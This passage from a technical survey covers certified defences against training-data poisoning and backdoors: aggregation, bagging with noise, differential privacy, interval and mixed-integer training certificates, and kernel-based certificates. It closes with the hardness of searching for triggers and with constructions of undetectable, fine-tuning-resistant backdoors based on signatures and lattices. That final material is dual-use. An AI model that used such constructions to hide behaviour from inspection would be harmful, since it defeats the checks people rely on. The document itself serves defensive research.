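At worst, the attacker controls every model that sees a replaced example. If these models make up a share p of the vote, the attacker can lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's by at most p each, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2p. With samples of 100 from 60,000 images, even a unanimous prediction is certified against at most 414 replaced images. Each replacement counts only once because the attacked example keeps its place in the list from which the samples are drawn.

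In theory, random samples are slightly harder to poison than fixed parts. Levine and Feizi calculate that 200 changed labels out of 60,000 would affect 15.4% of models trained with 50 random labels each, compared with at most 16.7% of models trained with fixed parts of the same size. But nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models and allow for the error.

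In practice, splitting the training set into fixed parts has certified more predictions than drawing random samples from it. According to Wang and colleagues, Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and 25% respectively, with an error probability of 0.1%, although they allow for a somewhat more general attacker. That error probability covers only a test set of fixed size, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows as a deployed system answers more queries.

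BagFlip, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), combines bagging with discrete noise. It draws a random sample of examples and then replaces some pixel values and labels with random ones. The budget limits how many examples the attacker can poison and how many values the attacker can change in each, but not the size of each change. It can also limit how many values the attacker can change in the test input.

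### When the trigger has a size limit

Aggregation allows a trigger of any size because it compares two models on the same triggered input. Leaving out the seed and settings, write D for the clean training set, D′ for the poisoned one, x for a clean input and x′ for the same input with a trigger. The guarantee is

f(A(D′), x′) = f(A(D), x′)

If the trigger has a size limit, a certificate can compare the triggered input with the clean one:

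f(A(D′), x′) = f(A(D), x)

Under the second guarantee, if the clean model labels the clean digit correctly, the poisoned model also labels the triggered digit correctly. This guarantee doesn't require assuming that the trigger fails on the clean model. However, full-contrast patches may again be too large for it to cover, as they are for local certificates.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a formula that shows the cost of adding the trigger. It combines bagging with Gaussian noise on the training and test images. Suppose the attacker changes m of n training images by an L2 distance of at most ε_f each, and the test image by at most ε_te. A model that sees s of the changed images then faces a combined change of √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²). The difference between the clean and attacked vote shares is at most

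τ = Σ Pr[s] · (2Φ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / 2σ) − 1)

where the sum covers every possible s. As with plain bagging, the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2τ.

The table shows the result when the attacker changes 0.5% of the training images and each model is trained on a sample of 100. The other settings, σ = 1 and a limit of 1 on each change, are among those that Rose and Oprea use to certify a classifier for the digits 1 and 7.

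| What the attacker may change | Noise | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, by any amount | None | 79 points |
| Training images, by up to 1 each | σ = 1 | 33 points |
| Training images and the test image, by up to 1 each | σ = 1 | 89 points |

When the changes to the training images are small, adding noise more than halves the lead needed to certify a prediction. Allowing a trigger of the same size in the test image more than cancels this benefit, because every model has to classify that image, while only 39% of the models are trained on any changed image.

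The formula uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Total variation is the simplest of a family of measures called f-divergences, and it overstates the lead needed. For a trigger of size 1 and clean training data, it requires a lead of 77 points, while the exact smoothing formula requires 68. Rose and Oprea use a range of f-divergences called hockey-stick divergences. The exact values of these would give the largest certificate possible from the vote shares alone. Rose and Oprea calculate upper bounds on these values, so their certificates may be smaller than that.

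### What the f-divergence framework adds

Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination of noise and attack. Rose and Oprea calculate a separate bound for each source of randomness and combine the bounds by general rules. They set four limits on the attacker: the number of training examples changed, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them.

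The framework exactly reproduces BagFlip's certificate and the bagging certificate for replaced examples. It also gives RAB's certificate if the attacker has a single combined budget for the whole training set. The analysis also found some slack in BagFlip's certificate: the proof effectively assumes that each model has access to which examples were in its sample, but the models do not use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

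Its main new result concerns attackers who change a limited number of images by a limited L1, L2 or L∞ distance. Plain bagging ignores the size of each change, and RAB accounts for the number of changed images only through the combined size of the changes. BagFlip counts changed values, so its guarantee is no stronger when every pixel changes only slightly. The framework also covers label changes when the labels and the features have different numbers of possible values, which BagFlip cannot do.

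The improvement over RAB was large on the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could alter each training image and the test image by an L2 distance of up to 1, but could not change labels. RAB could certify essentially no test images once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images. Rose and Oprea's method still certified more than 45% of test images when the attacker altered 2% of the training images, or about 260.

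The advantage of adding noise to bagging soon disappears as the allowed change to each training image grows. On all ten MNIST digits, with no trigger on the test image, noise substantially increased the certified budget when each training image could change by an L2 distance of 1, but made almost no difference at a distance of 2. A white 3×3 square can change an image by a distance of 3, so against BadNets-style poison a developer would do about as well with bagging alone.

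Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes, including telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, where some certificates covered changes to 3.5% of the training set. On tasks with ten classes, the noise harmed training more than it weakened the attack.

### Differential privacy

A training method that barely depends on any one person's data also barely depends on any one poisoned example. Differential privacy makes this idea precise. A randomized training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes,

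Pr[outcome from D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[outcome from D′] + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not distance. To see how this yields a poisoning certificate, suppose that δ = 0, ε = 0.1, and 90% of training runs label an input "stop" while 10% label it "speed limit". Each changed example can divide the larger share by at most e^0.1 and multiply the smaller one by at most that factor. After ten changes, "stop" still has at least 33% and "speed limit" at most 27%. After 11, the bounds cross, so the certificate covers up to ten changed examples.

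The usual private training method, DP-SGD, picks a random batch of examples at each step, limits the size of each example's contribution to the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Its guarantee applies to the distribution over training runs, so a developer who trains and deploys one private model has no certificate for that model's predictions. To get certified predictions, the developer has to train many models and use their majority vote.

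A single pair (ε, δ) describes this distribution only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the smallest valid δ for every ε, so noisy training and a noisy test input can be combined numerically. The resulting certificates cover added or removed training examples together with a trigger of limited L2 size. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023), which did not fully account for how the effect of poison grows with the budget.

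The same approach can add a limit on the trigger's effect to Deep Partition Aggregation. If a developer randomly picks one of N models, each trained on a separate part of the data, R changed examples affect the chosen model with probability at most R/N. If they don't affect it, the attacker has to rely on the trigger alone, and noise on the test input limits the trigger's effect. Rose and Oprea take this result from the differential-privacy paper and prove it again within their own framework. Both proofs use hockey-stick divergences.

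### Costs and conditions

The table covers the methods with comparable results. "Changes" means insertions or deletions. The fourth column gives the share of test images that the ensemble labels correctly and certifies at the stated budget.

| Method | What the attacker may change | Data and certified budget | Certified share | Ordinary accuracy | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any training examples | MNIST, 448 changes | 50% | 95.85% | 1,200 |
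| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any training examples | CIFAR-10, 9 changes | 50% | 70.16% | 50 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any training examples | German traffic signs, 20 changes | 50% | 89.20% | 50 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, label version | Labels only | CIFAR-10, 392 labels | 50% | 89.02% | 1,000 |
| Finite Aggregation | Any training examples | CIFAR-10, 10 changes | 50.31% | 70.44% | 1,600 |
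| Random samples, including bagging | Any training examples | CIFAR-10, 10 poisoned examples | Under 40% | – | – |
| Rose and Oprea | Training images and test image, by L2 up to 1 each | Digits 1 and 7, 2% of images | Over 45% | – | 10,000 |

Training time depends on how much data each model trains on as well as the number of models. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about a minute and a half each on one graphics processor, or 75 minutes in total, because each one trained on only a fiftieth of the data. Finite Aggregation with d = 32 multiplies that work by 32. RAB takes more compute per model because every model trains on a noisy copy of the full training set. All these methods also run the whole ensemble on every new input.

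Lower accuracy may be a greater obstacle. An ensemble classified 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Gao and colleagues reported 94.82% for ordinary training, although the two experiments used different networks. Splitting the data could lower accuracy even more when some classes have few examples. It is an open question whether useful budgets are possible for language models.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the models' training separate. Levine and Feizi found that the standard code they started from scaled each image using averages computed over the entire training set. A single poisoned image could then have influenced every model slightly, so they recalculated the averages within each part. The problem is more serious when a developer starts all the models from the same downloaded network. If that network contains a backdoor, every model may inherit it, and the certificate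 gives no protection because it covers only the data used afterwards. Tuning the settings on the suspect data could also let poisoned examples influence every model, since the proof treats those settings as fixed.

A buyer who receives a finished network cannot apply any of these methods to it. The certificate covers an ensemble that someone trained in the prescribed way, and it holds only if that person is honest about the hash function, seeds and code. To certify an ordinary training run that produces one network, a developer has to bound the effect of poisoned data on the training steps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes this approach as complementary to aggregation.

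## Bounding everything a training run could produce

To certify an ordinary training run, the verifier replaces the parameters θ with a set that contains every value the attacker could cause. It starts from the known initial parameters and updates the set at each training step, allowing for every change within the poisoning budget. At the end, it checks whether every θ in the set gives the same label for a given input. If so, claim (c) holds for that input.

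The result is a certificate for a single network. The developer computes the set once and can then use it to check any number of inputs.

### Two training steps by hand

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example, and the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Each training step averages the gradients of some examples, multiplies the average by the step size and subtracts the result from the parameters.

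Consider a model with one parameter, which multiplies its input x by θ. Its loss on an example with target y is ½(θx − y)². The training set contains the example (1, 1) twice, and the attacker may move the target of one copy to any value y between 0 and 1. The two gradients are θ − 1 and θ − y, with an average of θ − (1 + y)/2. Training starts from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1:

1. After one step, θ₁ = 0.05(1 + y), which lies in [0.05, 0.10].
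2. After two steps, θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.1(θ₁ − (1 + y)/2) = 0.095(1 + y), which lies in [0.095, 0.19].

Plain interval arithmetic gives a wider range for the second step. It uses only the bounds [0.05, 0.10] on θ₁ and [0.5, 1] on (1 + y)/2, so it puts the average gradient between −0.95 and −0.40. Subtracting a tenth of that from θ₁ gives [0.09, 0.195]. This range is too wide because θ₁ appears twice in the update, and reaching 0.195 would require θ₁ to be 0.10 in one place and 0.05 in the other.

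This small error grows with every step:

| Steps | True range of θ | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.05, 0.10] | [0.05, 0.10] |
| 2 | [0.095, 0.19] | [0.09, 0.195] |
| 10 | [0.33, 0.65] | [0.09, 0.89] |
| 20 | [0.44, 0.88] | [−0.77, 2.09] |
| 50 | [0.50, 0.99] | [−28.4, 29.8] |

The true range stabilizes because training converges to the average target, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The computed interval widens by 10% at each step, plus 0.05 for the movable target. If the model answers "positive" whenever θx is above zero, the verifier can certify that answer at x = 1 for the first 12 steps. From step 13, the interval includes negative values of θ, so the verifier returns "unknown", although the attacker cannot push θ below 0.37.

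The final check can also include a trigger. Suppose training stops after two steps and a trigger can change the test input x = 2 by up to 0.5. The verifier multiplies [0.09, 0.195] by [1.5, 2.5] and gets [0.135, 0.49], so the answer is "positive" for every combination of poisoned target and trigger. This check compares the triggered input with the clean one, so it needs a limit on the trigger. As with voting, the verifier can instead check a triggered input exactly as it arrives, which requires no such limit.

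### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, carry an interval for every parameter through the training of a neural network. They call the method Abstract Gradient Training. Each step uses a batch of b examples, of which the attacker may have changed n:

1. The program bounds each example's gradient for every θ in the current intervals, leaving the example as it is. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
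2. It bounds the gradient again, this time also allowing the largest permitted change to the example's features and label.
3. For each parameter, it finds the n examples whose changes would raise the upper bound most. It uses the bounds from step 2 for those examples and the bounds from step 1 for the rest. It finds the lower bound in the same way.
4. It averages these bounds and uses them to update the parameter intervals.

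The third step loosens the bound because the n worst examples for one parameter are usually not the worst for another. The bound covers an attacker who could choose a different set of examples for every parameter, which no real attacker can do.

If the attacker can replace training examples with anything, the gradients from those examples can be arbitrarily large. The developer then has to clip gradients, setting every value above κ to κ and every value below −κ to −κ. With clipping, replacing 100 examples in a batch of 10,000 can shift the average gradient for a parameter by at most 0.02κ. If the attacker can't make arbitrary replacements, the training procedure stays unchanged.

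The budget n applies to each batch, not to the whole training set. If a developer knows only that a contributor supplied 300 examples, all 300 could be in the same batch, so the developer has to set n to 300 for every batch. Larger batches help because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of the average.

For backdoors, the program bounds the network's output over every θ in the final intervals and every triggered version of the input in a specified set, such as all inputs within a given L∞ distance. Sosnin and colleagues' claim that methods based on partitioning cannot reason about backdoors is true only if the certificate must compare the triggered input with the clean one.

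### Results of Abstract Gradient Training

The main backdoor experiment used OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out the rarest disease, drusen. They then added the drusen scans, which they assumed an attacker might have tampered with, and retrained only the network's fully connected layers. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them drusen.

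When the attacker could change only the images, altering about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 in L∞ was enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy below the network's accuracy before retraining. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer shows that adding the new data was worth the risk. When the attacker could change only the labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the same level at about 600 scans, a fifth of the drusen scans in each batch.

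Allowing a trigger weakened the guarantee much more. Even with no poisoned data, a trigger limit of 0.009 reduced the certified accuracy to below 50%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. A full-contrast patch changes pixels by far more than 0.009. Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter verifier at test time would improve the result. The certificate also takes the earlier layers as given, so it does not cover a backdoor already in them.

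An experiment on MNIST compared Abstract Gradient Training with voting when the attacker could change only labels. Each digit was first reduced to 32 numbers, which were assumed to be clean. Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method, used 3,000 models and certified at least as many predictions as Abstract Gradient Training at every attack budget. Abstract Gradient Training did better than randomized smoothing, but only against a few changed labels. Its whole training run took three steps, each on all 60,000 digits. Such short runs are typical of Abstract Gradient Training, which often needs larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers normally use.

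Bounds also become looser as networks get larger, especially as they get deeper. Multi-class classification is harder to certify than binary classification or regression, because the usual multi-class loss has loose interval bounds. The largest network in the experiments, PilotNet, predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Again, poisoning could affect only the fully connected layers, through small errors in the recorded angles.

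The computation takes little compute compared with most methods in this field. A PilotNet step took 53 seconds with bounds and 42 without. The relative overhead was larger for the retinal scans, where a step took 0.96 seconds with bounds and 0.10 without.

### FullCert

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) also uses intervals, but allows the attacker to change every feature of every training example by up to ε in L∞, and the test input by up to ε′. Labels stay fixed. FullCert treats training and prediction as one calculation and carries intervals through all of it, so a certificate covers poisoning and a small trigger together.

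Lorenz and colleagues explain why such calculations can diverge. When interval arithmetic subtracts one interval from another, their widths add up, so the parameter intervals can never shrink. Training can still make progress while the intervals lie entirely to one side of the possible optima, because every possible gradient then moves the parameters toward them. Once the intervals overlap the possible optima, the gradient range includes both directions. In the worked example, this happens at step 6, when the upper end of the interval passes 0.5. The lower end, which had been rising, then starts to fall.

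They tested small networks on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking half-circles, and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Starting from untrained networks, they certified correct predictions for 75% of test points on Two-Moons with ε = ε′ = 0.001, and for 60% of the digits with ε = ε′ = 0.0001. Guessing would be right about half the time. Starting from a network already trained on 100 trusted examples gave better results, since the remaining training had to change the network less.

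The smallest change an attacker could make to a stored pixel, 1/255, is about 40 times the radius certified for the digits. The result shows that the calculation works on real images, but it does not rule out any backdoor that an attacker could save in an image file. Lorenz and colleagues also warn that their program does not account for rounding errors, although they expect the effect to be negligible.

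### MIBP-Cert

Much of the widening comes from treating repeated uses of the same quantity as independent. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this within each training step by writing the whole step, including the network's output, the loss, the gradients and the update, as a set of equations. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest and largest value each parameter can take. The problem is called a mixed-integer bilinear program because the equations multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs and use yes-or-no variables to record whether each ReLU is active.

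In the worked example, the solver would treat the update as 0.9θ₁ + 0.05(1 + y) and return the true range, [0.095, 0.19]. Each step now shrinks the interval by a tenth before the movable target widens it again, so its width never exceeds 0.5.

The method still loses information between steps, because it keeps only a separate interval for each parameter. Suppose the example had two inputs, both equal to 1, and a parameter for each. The two parameters would always be equal, but after one step the intervals would also allow one to be 0.05 and the other 0.10. The solver also lets the attacker change the data at every step, whereas a real attacker has to commit to one training set.

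The table compares certified accuracy on Two-Moons for networks with two layers of 20 neurons. The attacker could change every feature of every training point by up to ε. Times are for one pass through the data at the smallest ε.

| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 0.04 s |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% | 0.01 s |
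| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 19 s |

Exact steps made no difference at the smaller radii but added about ten points at the largest. At ε = 0.01, they also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 11.2 points for FullCert to less than 0.1 for MIBP-Cert. The FullCert figures come from its own paper, where certificates can also allow a small change to the test input, so the comparison may slightly favour MIBP-Cert.

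On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases at ε = 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%. MIBP-Cert's certificates assume that the test input is unchanged, so they cover a trigger only if the developer runs the certification on the input as received, with the trigger already in it.

The solver can also handle changes that are not defined by a simple distance. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 older adults and asked what would happen if some of them had rated their mental health one level too high. For 91.5% of test cases, no such errors in the training data could have changed the prediction, although the model's overall accuracy was only 56.3%.

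Computation time rises quickly with network size because each step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter. One pass through the Two-Moons data took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. The solver also explores more branches as the budget ε increases. With batches of 100, it explored 116 branches in the first two steps at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

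### Solving the whole run at once

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the remaining slack by putting everything into one optimisation problem. It has three parts:

- For each training example, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker has changed it, and other variables hold its new features and label. The yes-or-no variables can add up to no more than the budget n.
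- Equations describe every training step, and each step uses the parameters from the one before. An example that appears in several steps has the same changed values in all of them.
- Further equations compute the final model's predictions on a test set. The solver looks for the changes that cause the most errors.

As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the most damaging attack it has found, which is a real attack that anyone could carry out, and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that no attack can do more damage than the one it found, so the method is sound and complete. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

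So far this works only for very small problems. Every experiment used a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem:

| Data | Training and test examples | Inputs to the model | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two kinds of flower) | 80 and 20 | 4 | 8 examples, in any way |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 and 89 | 10 | 50 targets, by up to 0.5 each |
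| Halfmoons (two half-circles) | 100 and 40 | 9 | Different numbers of labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could change at most five labels. There are about 4.1 million ways to change at most four labels, few enough for a computer to retrain the model on each one, and about 79 million ways to change at most five. For label changes, exact certification therefore goes only slightly beyond brute force. Brute force cannot handle feature changes, though, because features have infinitely many possible values.

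Even an incomplete run can be useful. Earlier interval and step-by-step methods guaranteed an accuracy of 0% on all of these problems. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has more weight. In the diabetes experiment, the worst attack worked by altering the targets so that the training loss swung up and down instead of settling.

Sosnin and colleagues describe how to certify against backdoors by also letting the attacker change the test inputs, but they did not run this version. The proof also depends on the solver's arithmetic, so Szász and colleagues' warning about shortcuts in such programs applies.

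### Fixed seed and fixed order

The exact method assumes that the initial parameters and the order of the training data are fixed, and that the attacker can influence training only through the permitted changes to the data. Abstract Gradient Training, FullCert and MIBP-Cert make the same assumptions, according to Sosnin and colleagues. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the seed, the settings and every intermediate parameter, because the certificate covers all allowed datasets, including the one a fully informed attacker would choose. It does not cover an attacker who can change the seed.

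The certificate applies to one seed. If the developer retrains with another, the new model needs its own certificate, because the old one does not guarantee the new model's robustness.

Fixing the order also excludes some ordinary kinds of poisoning. In the exact method, each changed example must keep its place in the sequence of batches. This fits an attacker who alters or replaces images in an existing collection, but not one who adds nine images to a web crawl, because the additions could move the other images into different batches. Abstract Gradient Training can allow additions and deletions within a batch, as long as the other examples stay in place. Sosnin and colleagues mention that it could drop the fixed order by taking the worst bounds over the whole dataset at each step, which would make the intervals wider.

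### Certificates through the neural tangent kernel

Another approach uses the neural tangent kernel instead of following the training steps. The kernel measures how strongly training on one example affects the model's output on another. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at those inputs. In the model θx, the gradient at x is x, so the kernel is 1 × 2 = 2 for the inputs 1 and 2, and 1 × 1 = 1 for the input 1 with itself. A training step on the input 1 therefore moves the output at 2 twice as far as the output at 1.

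The kernel of this model never changes, because x does not depend on θ. In an ordinary network it drifts as the weights change. The wider the layers, the less each weight needs to move, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training. With a suitable loss function, the trained network then gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose score for a test input t is

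score(t) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i)

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, either +1 or −1, Q(t, i) is the kernel between that example and t, and αᵢ is a weight, set during training, between 0 and a constant C. The best weights satisfy a known set of equations and inequalities, so a verifier can describe the result of training without following each step, and its bounds do not widen as training gets longer.

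*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a certificate called QPCert. The attacker may change the features of some training examples by up to δ, but not their labels. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value of every kernel entry under those changes. A solver then looks for kernel values and weights that would reverse the sign of the score. If none exist, the verifier certifies the prediction. To include a trigger, the verifier also lets the test example's features change by up to δ, which widens the bounds on Q(t, i).

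The method needs two yes-or-no variables per labelled example, so it suits tasks with few labels. Gosch and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the features of their neighbours. On part of Cora-ML, a network of research papers, they used 20 labelled papers and 1,215 unlabelled ones, so the solver needed only 40 such variables. The method certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change all the labelled papers. Voting cannot certify predictions in that case, because an attacker who can change every example can affect every model. For small δ, the certificates were close to the strongest attacks found, but they were looser for large δ because the solver treats each kernel entry as if it could vary separately.

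*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernel to certify against an attacker who changes labels. Labels do not affect the kernel, so the verifier does not need bounds on the kernel's entries and the answer can be exact. The method is practical only for graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML.

"Exact" here refers to the infinitely wide network. In a real network, the kernel changes during training, and the network's output can differ from the support vector machine's. Gosch and colleagues state that, with high probability over the random initial weights, this difference is at most proportional to ln h/√h, where h is the width of the narrowest layer. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 1,000,000 neurons reduces this quantity only about 16-fold. A prediction is safe in the finite network if its worst-case score exceeds the difference, but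 checking this requires the constant of proportionality. All the experiments in the QPCert paper used the support vector machine itself, so their certified accuracies apply to the infinitely wide limit, not to any network of ordinary size.

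## What inspection of a finished model cannot establish

A buyer who has only a finished network cannot produce the certificates for training data. The buyer can still search the network for triggers or run a verifier on it, but results in complexity theory show that some networks are very hard to check for triggers, whoever made them. Results in cryptography also show that a dishonest trainer can build certain kinds of backdoored network that no efficient test can tell from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

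### The difficulty of searching for a trigger

A network is locally robust if it gives every input in a region the same label. One input with a different label disproves this, and running the network once on that input confirms it. The class co-NP consists of problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly in this way. Local certification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows an efficient method for any co-NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

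A search for a backdoor asks whether *there is* a trigger such that *every* input carrying it receives the attacker's label. Checking a proposed trigger means showing that it works on every input, which is a co-NP problem. To show that no trigger exists, the defender has to find, for each candidate, an input on which it fails. Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which each switch between "there is" and "every" adds a level. Wurm proves in a September 2026 preprint that the trigger problem is complete for the second level when each pixel of the trigger must come from a finite list of values.

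The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, a puzzle might have two variables, u and v, each 0 or 1, and two conditions, "u or v" and "u or not v". The trigger sets u, and v stands for the rest of the image. The network has one score that counts how many conditions hold, and a fixed score of 1.5 for the attacker's label. If u is 1, both conditions hold and the attacker's label loses, 1.5 to 2. If u is 0, exactly one condition holds, whatever v is, and the attacker's label wins, 1.5 to 1. Setting u to 0 is therefore a working trigger. With hundreds of variables, finding a trigger means finding values for the patch that make the attacker's label win whatever the rest of the image contains, and Wurm shows that every problem on the second level can take this form.

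Suppose a defender had a perfect verifier that could instantly determine whether any given property holds for every input in a region. The defender could use it to check whether each possible trigger works on every input in the region. For a 3×3 patch at a known position, this would take 512 checks if each pixel is black or white, and about 4.7 × 10²¹ if each pixel can take 256 grey levels.

Wurm's theorem implies that no way of choosing the questions can always keep their number polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a level just above co-NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. If it does not collapse, a backdoor scanner that uses only a polynomial number of robustness checks must give no answer, or a wrong one, on some networks.

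The theorem concerns the hardest networks, so many others may be easy to check. The black-and-white patch above is one easy case, and Pham and Sun's procedure cleared many small digit networks. The proof does not show how often ordinary training produces a hard network.

The theorem also uses the strict definition of a trigger, which must work on every input in a region defined by linear inequalities, even if the region includes images of pure noise. Wurm leaves open the complexity of questions about the proportion of inputs on which a trigger works. The preprint is recent, and its sole author discloses that an AI model helped draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself.

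It is also unknown whether the problem stays as hard when the trigger's pixels can take any real value. In Wurm's networks, a pixel value of exactly one half makes both "u" and "not u" count as false, so an attacker can avoid choosing between them. Wurm gives a formula for which one half works as a trigger but 0 and 1 do not, and suggests this may explain why search methods such as Neural Cleanse sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

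The suggestion is plausible for patches restricted to black and white, but weaker for ordinary images. With 256 grey levels, the attacker could use 128/255, which is close enough to one half for the trigger in Wurm's example to work.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some settings an attacker can deliberately build a network that is hard to inspect for backdoors. Worst-case hardness alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't provide a way to construct such a network. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key and sells customers a service that makes tiny changes to an application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's model approves it.

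They define undetectability by comparing two training procedures, one honest and one dishonest. A test receives a model from one of them and has to decide which. Its advantage is

|Pr[test flags an honest model] − Pr[test flags a backdoored model]|

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the problem size. The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training, so the definition applies to two populations of models, not to one particular model.

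The result depends on how much access the test has. A black-box test can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a white-box test has the complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, and it matters most for verifiers because methods such as interval propagation and branch and bound use the weights.

In both cases the backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data. If it were noticeably less accurate, measuring its accuracy would distinguish the two.

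### A backdoor based on digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that proves who approved a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Producing a valid signature for a new message without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a signature check to an existing model. The modified model gives the attacker's label to any input that contains a valid signature of its own contents, and the original model's label to every other input. Someone with the secret key can alter any input so that it triggers the backdoor, but nobody else can find an input on which the two models differ.

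The theorem applies to every training procedure. It requires only that secure signature schemes exist, which they do if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. The input must be long enough to hold the signature, and the trigger changes at most one more bit than the signature contains. A 2,048-bit signature would not fit in a 784-pixel image of a digit at one bit per pixel, but it would affect only about 1.4% of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input.

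Black-box tests cannot detect this backdoor, but someone who reads the weights may recognise the part of the network that checks signatures. Even then, they cannot use it to make a triggered input. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, therefore have no single pattern to find.

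Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy and cannot alter the vote, so every gradient is exactly zero. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that its weights did not change. Even without this conversion, many natural versions of a backdoor that checks inputs for a digital signature resist fine-tuning, because the check stays inactive on all the buyer's data.

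### A backdoor in the random weights

The second construction withstands white-box tests, but it covers far fewer networks. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the network has one hidden layer of cosines. Training draws the weights of that layer at random, leaves them alone, and then fits only the output layer. Each hidden neuron, or feature, computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

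where g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, b is a random number between 0 and 1, and g·x is the sum of the products of their entries.

The attacker has a secret vector k and draws each g from a slightly different distribution, in which g·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine feature by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. If g·k is 3.5, a feature of 0.8 becomes −0.8. The output is a weighted sum of the features, so its sign also reverses and the label changes. This works on every input whose output is not extremely close to zero.

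Without k, the altered weights look like ordinary Gaussian numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that distinguished the two could be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist such computers relies on them. The result holds even if the buyer sees the training data and all the weights. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of correct training must also cover those numbers.

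The trigger can be small compared with the input. For inputs with d values and any whole number c, the attacker can choose a trigger k that changes at most d^(1/c) values and has L2 length 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the trigger changes at most 100 values and has length 20. With c = 4, it changes at most ten values and has length about 6.3, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only about ten dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and does not give a safe size for any particular network.

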